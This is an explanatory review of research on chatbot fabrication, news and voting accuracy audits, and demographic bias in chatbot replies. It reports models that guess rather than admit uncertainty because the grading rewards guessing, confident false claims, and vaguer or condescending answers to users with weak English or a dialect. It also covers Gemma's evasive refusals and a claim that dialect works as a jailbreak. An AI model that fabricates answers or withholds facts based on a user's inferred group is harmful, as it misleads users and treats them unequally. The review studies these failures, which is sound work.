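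In an invented test of 100 questions, a model can answer 70 correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30. Under the usual rule, it scores 70 if it abstains on those 30. If it guesses, it gets about 6 more right and 24 wrong, so it scores about 76 and ranks higher. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for each error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The model still scores 70 if it abstains, but guessing lowers its score to about 76 − 72 = 4.

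Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit, but its scale may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. The researchers therefore doubt that adding a few tests for fabrication will help while the tests used to rank models reward guessing.

This argument about incentives does not establish how much fabrication would disappear if the grading changed. Guessing explains an invented birthday or quotation well, but it doesn't explain as well why a chatbot treats an old article as news or misreads a source. The authors attribute repeated falsehoods mainly to errors in the training text. Some mistakes occur because a model is bad at the task. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models read tokens rather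 than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Journalists grade the answers

The EBU and the BBC measured errors in AI assistants' answers to news questions in late May and early June 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, drawn from ones their audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They could also add their own questions, which brought the total to 3,113. The main percentages are based on 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Journalists graded these answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and added editorial comment.

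The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers, but this figure covers more than false statements. Sourcing was the largest category, with significant problems in 31% of answers, and an answer could fail there by giving no source at all. The better measure of false statements is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations.

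The ranking of the assistants also depends on whether sourcing problems are counted. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, because 72% had a serious sourcing problem. When only accuracy problems are counted, the four assistants had similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it.

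The results depended heavily on the question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A test with more questions about football would have produced a much lower average. The instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible may also have caused some sourcing errors that an ordinary question would not. The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, although they published many of the answers they objected to.

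The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round had used paid versions of three of the assistants. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance given the sample sizes of 362 and then 237 answers.

### NewsGuard's doubling

The much-quoted statistic that chatbots became twice as unreliable in a year comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news and records whether each response repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer. Ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025.

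Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts, and 18 of those answers, or 26%, were false. A year later they answered every prompt and 35% of their answers were false, an increase of about a third in the false share of answers. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, which covered 330 responses from 11 chatbots, falls in between.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim | False share of answers given |
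|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Correct debunks rose too, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures and fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a falsehood is than a refusal. Under the usual test scoring, with no penalty for errors, the 2025 chatbots score 65 points and the 2024 chatbots 51. If each falsehood loses one point, the 2024 chatbots score higher, by 33 to 30. With a three-point penalty, as in the example above, the 2024 chatbots score −3 and the 2025 chatbots −40. Some penalty seems right for political claims, because a refusal at least sends people elsewhere.

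NewsGuard blames web search for the change. Chatbots that had declined to discuss recent events began to look them up, and some of what they found was propaganda planted by Russian and other networks. That probably explains part of the rise, but the chatbots were also answering questions they used to decline, which may well have been harder. The audit cannot separate the two causes.

The scores for individual chatbots are unreliable because they are based on few answers and the false claims change from audit to audit. The Decoder, a news site about AI, listed the August 2025 results, which ran from 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini to 46.67% for Perplexity and 56.67% for Inflection's Pi. Each score matches a whole number of answers out of 30, so Claude's 10% means three false answers. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten claims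 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims just over 28% of the time, about the same as in June 2025. The upward trend did not continue, and the earlier rise may have reflected only a difficult set of claims in one month.

### A comparison with search engines

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and also examined how people would fare without a chatbot. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

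On average the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it correctly and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer about Le Point did not qualify because it raised doubts about its source only in the sixth paragraph.

NPR reported in its headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well", while NewsGuard presented its January result as a warning, but the results are quite close. One test found that just over 28% of responses repeated a falsehood, and the other found that about 25% failed to debunk one cleanly. NPR was more favourable mainly because it compared the chatbots with four search engines, using the same questions. It counted a search as a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood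 uncritically, so one sound link was enough to pass. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines left a false story completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. People using a search engine may see these summaries without having chosen to use AI, and Google offers no way to switch them off.

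Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reached more negative conclusions when it asked chatbots about fakes as they spread. In August 2026 it reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels, both before and after it had written about the claims (Full Fact, 2026). The early errors are easier to explain, because a chatbot with web access depends on somebody having already checked the story, and in the first hours often nobody has. The later errors suggest that publishing a fact check does not always correct a chatbot's answer.

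Full Fact also runs a benchmark with more routine questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers, every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions. More often, the chatbots presented old rules or figures as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to all four nations. These errors may matter more to most users than propaganda, because they concern what a person is entitled to.

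### Are the questions too unusual?

Companies often object that auditors ask questions that hardly anyone else asks. Google called NPR's questions "rare" and said that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. OpenAI made a similar complaint about a test before the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, Anthropic said that requests for advice on who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during a week in September.

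The objection is right about prevalence, because NewsGuard's 35% is the failure rate on questions about known falsehoods, not the share of all chatbot answers that are false. But the rarity of such questions doesn't help the people who ask them, and people who have just come across a false story are the most likely to ask about it. Anthropic's figure also leaves out much of what voters need, because a question about a registration deadline is not a request for advice on how to vote.

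In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put practical voting questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Of the answers, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its interface for programmers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared answers from both routes and found them similar.

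*AI and Elections*, by States United, an American group concerned with election rules, argues for such tests. Deadlines, ballot procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with each election. If a chatbot gives a date from the last election or a neighbouring state, a voter can miss the chance to vote and may discover the error too late to correct it.

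Other election audits give very different numbers. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The 36% and 13.9% figures could both be correct, because the studies used different questions in different months, and a chatbot has more chances to make a mistake in a long answer about a candidate's record than in giving a date.

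Separating ordinary questions from difficult ones is one way to address the companies' objection. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked each chatbot 15 ordinary questions per state about when, where and how to vote, and five adversarial questions based on past controversies or disputed claims. They collected 2,400 responses from the default consumer models of six developers. Even so, measuring how common false statements are in actual use would require a random sample of real conversations, and only the companies have those.

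### What false answers do to people

These audits all graded answers without measuring whether readers believed the false ones or acted on them, and few experiments have tested this. The most relevant, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), found that people learned as much about politics from talking to a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves. A chatbot that is right most of the time can leave its users better informed on average, even if a few of them pick up something false and harmful, which seems likely given the error rates above.

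Comparing chatbots with search matters because most people without a chatbot would not spend an afternoon reading official documents. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that a year earlier he would have told voters to stick to an internet search, but that AI tools were becoming increasingly accurate.

Surveys suggest that many users would not notice an error. In BBC research published alongside the news study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, says people follow bad advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of an error or take the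 system's judgement to be better than their own. Confident wording makes both more likely, and chatbots tend to word a guess the same way as a fact.

False statements can also harm third parties. In the BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news organisation less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. ChatGPT, citing the BBC, stated that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation only after the release of a wrongly convicted man. The BBC had reported that the new inquiry began while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who graded the answer thought it was so unfair to the police that it would have led to a formal complaint if the BBC had published it.

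Courts offer some of the clearest examples of damage, because judges check citations. In 2023 a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. The lawyers had believed the cases were real and had not looked them up, despite their professional duty to verify sources. Consultancies have had similar trouble. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported fabricated and misattributed citations in four publications by the accounting firm PwC in the Middle East. Tech.co's *AI Gone Wrong* notes that earlier GPTZero investigations had led PwC's rivals EY and KPMG to withdraw reports.

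For consumers the losses are smaller and harder to trace. Which? found Copilot wrongly telling travellers that they are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled flight, and ChatGPT wrongly claiming that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to the Schengen area. A person who buys insurance because of that claim loses little and may never learn that it wasn't required.

Medical studies have mostly tested chatbots' answers rather than followed patients. In February 2025, researchers publishing in BMJ Open asked five popular chatbots about areas of health already prone to misinformation. They warned that using chatbots without public education and oversight could amplify that misinformation (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The warning is reasonable, but it concerns a risk, and the models they tested are now nearly two years old. No one knows how many patients have been harmed by a chatbot's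 false medical statement. Unlike lawyers, who have to give courts citations, patients rarely have to show a doctor where an idea came from.

### Search, citations and abstention

Web search can give a model facts newer than its training text, but the evidence that it reduces false statements is mixed. The chatbots in NPR's test all had web access and did better than search engines. Yet NewsGuard found more falsehoods after chatbots gained search, and two of the three assistants that got the pope wrong linked to web pages in those answers. Search helps when good sources exist and the model reports them accurately. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who has tested several of the same chatbots, found that they are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

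The quality of the retrieved material therefore matters. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that models performed better when given selected evidence about claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. However, most of the claims were old, and curated evidence is missing when a story breaks. Fact-checkers can still help later, because Wack and other researchers found that models do much better on such questions once their training text includes fact-checking articles.

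Citations let readers check an answer, but they don't make it true. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. In an older test of 200 queries about where news content came from, ChatGPT's search tool was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A wrong citation may be worse than none if it leads readers to think a false claim has been checked.

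Abstention has the most direct effect, because a chatbot that declines to answer cannot state a falsehood. It also withholds true answers, and companies have been moving away from it. The EBU and BBC counted refusals on only 0.5% of questions, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Refusing to discuss the news at all is a crude form of abstention. Kalai and colleagues want a model to decline only when its confidence is below a stated threshold, which requires the model to have some measure of its own uncertainty. There is evidence that models have one, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, though less so after the later training that turned it into a chatbot.

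## Demographic bias: kinds, tests and findings

A chatbot often has clues about the user, such as a stored first name, a way of writing or a remark about work, and its answers can change with them. The audits of news and voting answers did not take into account who was asking. Bias can also affect how a chatbot describes or judges people outside the conversation.

### Three kinds of bias

Representational harm, or demeaning and stereotyped portrayal, can come from a chatbot's own persona. In 2023 Meta introduced Liv, an AI-run profile on Instagram and Facebook presented as a Black, queer mother of two. According to *Stereotypically Yours*, Liv's posts focused on Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. The profile went viral in 2025, critics called it a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut it down.

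Unequal allocation means that a system distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly between groups. The classic test is a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with thousands of invented applications (described in Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, 2024). Applicants called Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those called Lakisha or Jamal. A language model that ranks CVs could discriminate in the same way, but the evidence on models conflicts. One 2023 study found that models' decisions favoured women, whose odds were about a third higher than men's, while a 2024 study found systematic discrimination against women and minorities. A third study found stereotypes about occupations in GPT-4, but they barely affected its assessment of cover letters.

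*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues found quality-of-service harm, meaning worse answers for some users. They placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when the biography described someone with weak English, little schooling or a home outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to sound condescending.

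Hiring decisions are usually a matter of third-person fairness, because the chatbot judges somebody other than the user. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI use "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user, and argue that people use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that even if a model never unfairly rejects a Black applicant, it might still give vaguer career advice to users whose names suggest low status.

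### Tailoring or stereotyping

A chatbot can have good reason to answer two users differently. If it knows a user is vegetarian, for example, it should leave steakhouses out of its restaurant recommendations. Different answers become a problem when the chatbot guesses something about a user from a group they seem to belong to.

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot, "Doctor give me new pill for blood pressure, I can eat grapefruit?" It answers, "Better not. Ask your pharmacist." The chatbot would have told a user who wrote fluent English that grapefruit raises the level of some blood pressure drugs but not others, that the effect can last more than a day, and that a pharmacist can check the name on the packet.

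The chatbot has good reasons to give him the short answer. His grammar suggests that English is not his first language, and he might misread a paragraph about drug levels. Pharmacists often simplify for customers, and people are grateful for it. A chatbot that ignored the way he writes would in effect serve only people who read English easily.

But he may read English far better than he writes it, he may have typed in a hurry, or he may be a nurse. The short answer also leaves out that his pill may be safe with grapefruit, and he can't object to the omission because he never sees the longer version. If the chatbot does this to everyone who writes as he does, they regularly get less medical information than other people.

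The second argument is stronger against the omission than against the simple wording. The chatbot could include all the facts in short sentences, or offer more detail. A reasonable test is whether the user would approve of the change if he saw both answers. He would often accept plainer wording, but not the loss of facts about his medicine.

### How bias enters

A model learns stereotypes from its training text, which also contains far more of some groups' language than others'. African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans that has its own consistent grammar, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, according to research cited by Haq and Saldías. This is partly because automated filters meant to remove low-quality or toxic pages discard a disproportionate share of text in the dialect.

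Human raters pass their own preferences to a chatbot through the reward model. Mire and colleagues found that reward models were on average about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. A chatbot trained on those scores moves towards the English the raters favoured.

The last route is inference during the conversation. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. A model may associate the name with a sex or an ethnic group and adjust its reply. It can also respond to the user's wording without connecting it to any group, and this matters a great deal for how researchers test for bias.

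### Three ways to test for it

A name-swap test gives a chatbot the same real or invented prompt twice, changing only the user's name. The tester tells the chatbot once that the user is called Emily and once that the user is called Jack. A judge, either a person or another model, reads both replies without knowing which name produced which. The judge decides whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would.

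The reverse cases are needed because a chatbot's replies vary by chance. If it suggested nursing half the time and medicine half the time, whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs would have Emily as the nurse and Jack as the doctor. Another quarter would have it the other way round. The name would have had no effect. Testers therefore subtract one from the other:

net rate = (pairs that fit the stereotype − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

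Small biases take very large tests to detect. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 requests for career advice, and the judge finds 70 pairs that fit a stereotype and 50 that reverse it. The net rate is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, but this difference could be chance. If the name made no difference, the 120 flagged pairs would split like coin tosses, and a gap of 20 or more would turn up in roughly one test out of 12. With a million requests and the same proportions, the counts would be 7,000 and 5,000, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain.

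Effects this small also matter only with heavy use. If this chatbot gave career advice five million times a day to users whose names it knew, a net rate of 0.2% would mean roughly 10,000 slanted answers daily. Someone who asked for such advice 50 times a year would get one about every ten years and would have no way to recognise it.

In a stated-profile test, the tester adds a line such as "User is a Black male" to the chatbot's memory and asks a question whose answer should not depend on race or sex, such as one about overtime pay. The tester then compares the answer with those given for other profiles and with no profile. This method makes the group explicit, but most people do not state their race before asking such a question.

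A dialect test gives a chatbot the same request in two dialects and compares the answers. For example, the tester writes "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" in one version and "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" in the other, then asks the same question after each. Neither version mentions race. The method comes from linguistics, where researchers since the 1960s have played recordings of the same content in two languages or dialects and asked listeners to judge the speakers. The test is realistic for people who write this way, but the two versions may also differ in formality, so a gap between the answers need not be a reaction to race.

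### OpenAI's name study

In October 2024, OpenAI published the largest name-swap test. Eloundou and colleagues sorted 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They generated new replies from six OpenAI models, giving the user names associated with women and men and with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. They then used GPT-4o to compare the replies in pairs.

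The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of prompts. It was higher on more open-ended tasks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, the rate exceeded 2% on requests to write a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by sex or race.

One prompt asked for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The chance of getting teaching or engineering ideas changed with the name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared. This sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust any test that uses only a few prompts.

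The gender result is the most reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names, so the low rates for race are less certain. The study used only each user's first message and held its wording constant, so it could not detect bias caused by how people write or what they write about. OpenAI tested its own products on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the exact test, although the company published instructions for simulating it.

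### Prejudice against a dialect

Seven weeks before OpenAI's paper, *Nature* published a more worrying result. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues argued that language models had learned a covert racism that tests explicitly mentioning race would miss. An earlier version, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes how the researchers gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, text in African American English or Standard American English and asked for judgements about the writer. They then asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal cases.

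The models tended to assign less prestigious jobs to writers of texts in African American English, and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Yet when prompts explicitly named African Americans, the same models produced comparatively positive stereotypes about them. The gap between the responses to the dialect and to the named group was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models trained with human feedback.

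The findings of Hofmann and colleagues do not contradict OpenAI's low rates, because the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues gave models a third-person task, judging a stranger from a sample of text, with dialect as the cue. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied ordinary help for a named user. The models in both studies are now old, so their rates should not be read as rates for current chatbots.

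### Stating an identity or sounding like it

In 2026 Haq and Saldías compared the two kinds of cue directly. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or White, or Singaporean. In others the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

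Gemma was the only model that refused. Stating that the user was Black raised its refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was White. Nearly all of its 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as asking for "the full prompt", and only 38 cited a policy or flatly declined. Gemma's replies to the Black salesman were also chattier. One reply gave a sentence on anarchism in Algeria and then wished him good luck with his sales work.

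Haq and Saldías found that refusals nearly disappeared when the user wrote in dialect, and they conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. Their counts suggest that most of the drop came instead from leaving out the user's biography. Gemma evaded the request 630 times when the biography said the user was Black and 116 times when the user wrote in African American English, but only 95 times when the user wrote in standard English and gave no biography. Only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, had clearly fewer than standard English without a biography.

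The completions in dialect were also slightly more negative in tone. The models' answers about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. referred vaguely to legal trouble when the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but mentioned his time in prison when the user wrote in dialect. The researchers treat this as a loss of protection, but in this example the blunter answer was also more informative. The researchers also wrote the dialect with a model's help rather than collecting it from speakers, and the African American version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which few people would type to a chatbot.

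### Different cues, different conclusions

Most bias studies signal a user's demographic group with a single cue and take the result as evidence of how the model treats that group in general. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is justified. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or sex. The researchers signalled the user's identity by first name, by dialect (for race only), by a real earlier chatbot conversation with a member of the group, or by an explicit statement.

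In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured, and the gap was too large to be chance. For example, GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users with some cues and less favourable with others. Results for sex conflicted in the same way, also in eight of the nine combinations.

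The replies depended more on the type of cue than on the group. When the same type of cue signalled race, the shifts in a model's answers for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. When different types of cue signalled the same race, the correlation was 0.66.

One reason is that models often fail to recognize the cue. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time when they stated their race, 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names, and about 10% from dialect. Earlier conversations gave it almost no information about race. Another reason is that cues also change other features of the text. The dialect versions were easier to read by a standard formula, and readability predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 seems to have reacted to the form of the sentences, since it never guessed that a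 user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model.

Tonneau and colleagues calculate that an audit using a single cue would get the direction of bias wrong in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of cues, which is a convention and not the truth. Dialect disagreed most often, in six of nine combinations, but its result is still the one that matters for someone who writes in that dialect. It is safer to read each test as measuring the response to one cue. OpenAI's low rates are therefore good evidence about names but weak evidence about race or sex in general. Likewise, a bad result from a dialect test doesn't prove that a model would treat a Black user badly if they wrote in standard English. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and publishing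 the result for each, with the range, instead of an average.

The models could reply only with yes, no or a number, so the test missed differences in tone or explanation. Many gaps were small. OLMo 2 showed a large dialect effect, but its favourable answers or salaries were still only between 8% lower and 8% higher than for standard English, depending on the kind of advice.

Results can also depend on the model. Abeliuk and colleagues asked models for advice in Spanish, introducing the user with a Chilean name that signals high or low social status. Across all nine subjects the effects were small and mostly not significant, but employment stood out. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to high-status names, by about half a standard deviation, and hedged more with low-status ones. Qwen 2.5 7B was more positive towards low-status names, and the newer Qwen 3.6 27B showed no significant difference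 in tone.

### Topics as stand-ins for identity

The topics people talk about can also reveal their demographic characteristics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 real chatbot conversations and added a question about salary, health, benefits, law or politics to the end of each. The participants had stated their age, sex, ethnicity and other details. Three openly available models answered the questions.

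The differences between groups were often statistically significant but tiny. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between any two groups, but an individual conversation could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic was usually the best predictor of the recommendation. The models suggested higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgets or job hunting.

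A model can treat groups differently even without information about which group a user belongs to, because groups tend to discuss different topics. Younger users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary suggestions. Women and non-binary users more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and these conversations led to more liberal answers on politics. Some links have no obvious explanation. For example, people who had chatted about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

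A chat about job hunting could justify suggesting a modest salary to an unemployed person who needs an offer quickly, but it did not here, because the question already listed the job, the city and the applicant's experience. The researchers added the questions to conversations in which nobody had asked them, so the effects may be weaker or stronger in real chats. Still, fairness tests should also check the effect of earlier conversations, because an unemployed user of any race may lose more from the topic of the last conversation than from the name on the account.

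### Messages aimed at women, men and older people

In the tests described so far, the user's identity was supposed to be irrelevant, but advertisers and campaigners ask for text aimed at a particular group. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 1,320 short messages for or against fossil fuels, each on a given theme and for a given sex, age group and American region.

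Islam scored each message's forcefulness by adding the balance of active over passive verbs, the balance of certain words ("will", "must") over hedges ("might", "could"), and a small amount for each command. GPT-4o's messages to men averaged 0.56 and its messages to women 0.33. Llama's averaged 0.12 and about zero, and Mistral's difference could have been due to chance. All three models used more certain language for men. Words like "smart" and "adventure" were more common in messages to men, and words like "warm" and "beautiful" in messages to women.

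The messages also showed stereotypes about age. In a smaller set of 48 messages without regions or themes, the odds of warm words such as "kind" and "caring" were three to six times as high in messages to people over 65 as in messages to everyone else. Islam argues that adding context makes the bias worse, but the evidence is weak because the smaller set had too few messages to test for forcefulness.

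Users asked for some of this difference when they told the model to write for men of 70 or women of 20, and mentioning grandchildren to the older men may be appropriate. Giving women a more hesitant argument for solar panels is harder to justify. Islam measured the wording of the messages and not their effect on readers, so nobody knows whether the firmer ones persuaded anyone.

### Replies to people in distress

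In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined tailoring in chatbots' replies to people in distress. They used 1,154 social media posts expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 153 about loneliness without any such thoughts. None of the original posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, disability or immigration status. They placed one sentence in front of each post, such as "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher", and six models replied to every version.

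The usual measures of safety, the rates of recognising the risk and of pointing to crisis support, differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. Models differed much more. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 96% to 98%.

The explanations for the distress did change with the stated identity. One writer was worried about rent, a relationship and recovery from surgery. When the post included "I'm White", a model mentioned financial worries. When it included "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote nearly the same sentence but replaced the financial worries with "your immigration status", which the writer had never described as a problem. Gemini attributed the distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% of replies to one set of posts and 8.7% in the other, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities.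 For immigrants the figures were 14% and 34%. Phi-4-mini almost never did this. Across all six models, this was more common in replies to the lonely posts than to the suicidal ones from the same forum (5.8% against 1.9%).

Goel and colleagues call this pattern "compassionate othering" because such a reply can sound unusually understanding. The explanation may even be right, since discrimination does contribute to distress. People who open with "I'm an immigrant" also usually mean it to be relevant, so the experiment's wording encourages the inference to some extent. But when the opening was "I'm a teacher", the models treated that as a cause in at most 1.4% of replies. A person who has just explained what is wrong and hears a different explanation may well conclude that the chatbot was not paying attention.

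Although the models paid attention to users' identity, they seldom offered resources specific to it. Users who said they were gay, lesbian, bisexual or trans received a specialised resource, such as a helpline for LGBTQ+ people, in 15% to 28% of replies. Immigrants received one in fewer than 3% of replies, though they were the group whose distress the models were most likely to blame on identity. The study covers only single replies, so it can't show whether a model would stop blaming a user's identity after the user corrected it.

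### Companions with a race

In a companion app, the chatbot itself may have a race. *Stereotypically Yours* tested three models by telling them to be a person of a given race, sex, age and income. The models then filled in two psychological questionnaires, one on aggression (scored from 29 to 145) and one on submissive behaviour (16 to 80). The table shows how many points male characters scored above or below an otherwise identical White man. An asterisk marks differences that chance does not easily explain.

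| Character | Aggression: GPT-5-nano | Aggression: Ministral 14B | Aggression: Qwen 3.5 9B | Submissiveness: GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness: Ministral 14B | Submissiveness: Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3* | +9.2* | +1.5 | +5.9* | +11.8* | +5.0* |
| Black | +1.1 | +21.3* | +7.7* | −0.8 | +3.4* | −0.2 |
| Hispanic | −0.2 | +24.6* | +9.5* | +0.8 | +7.9* | +3.5* |
| Indigenous | +3.0 | +32.5* | +10.3* | +0.2 | +7.2* | +3.3* |

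All three models made Asian characters more submissive, in line with an old stereotype. Their results for aggression differed, and Ministral's large gaps arose mainly because its White characters were unusually mild. Answering a questionnaire is also different from being a companion, and a character that rates itself as quarrelsome may still be pleasant company.

The researchers then interviewed 12 users of companion apps, who tried two versions of a chatbot. One mentioned its race in conversation. The other was instructed that it had no race, although the users had chosen one for it. Nearly everyone preferred the second, and some thought it played the chosen race better. Participants also wanted different things. One Asian participant would have liked an Asian father figure for comfort after a bad day, and another participant complained that a Black companion was too meek for a Black person.

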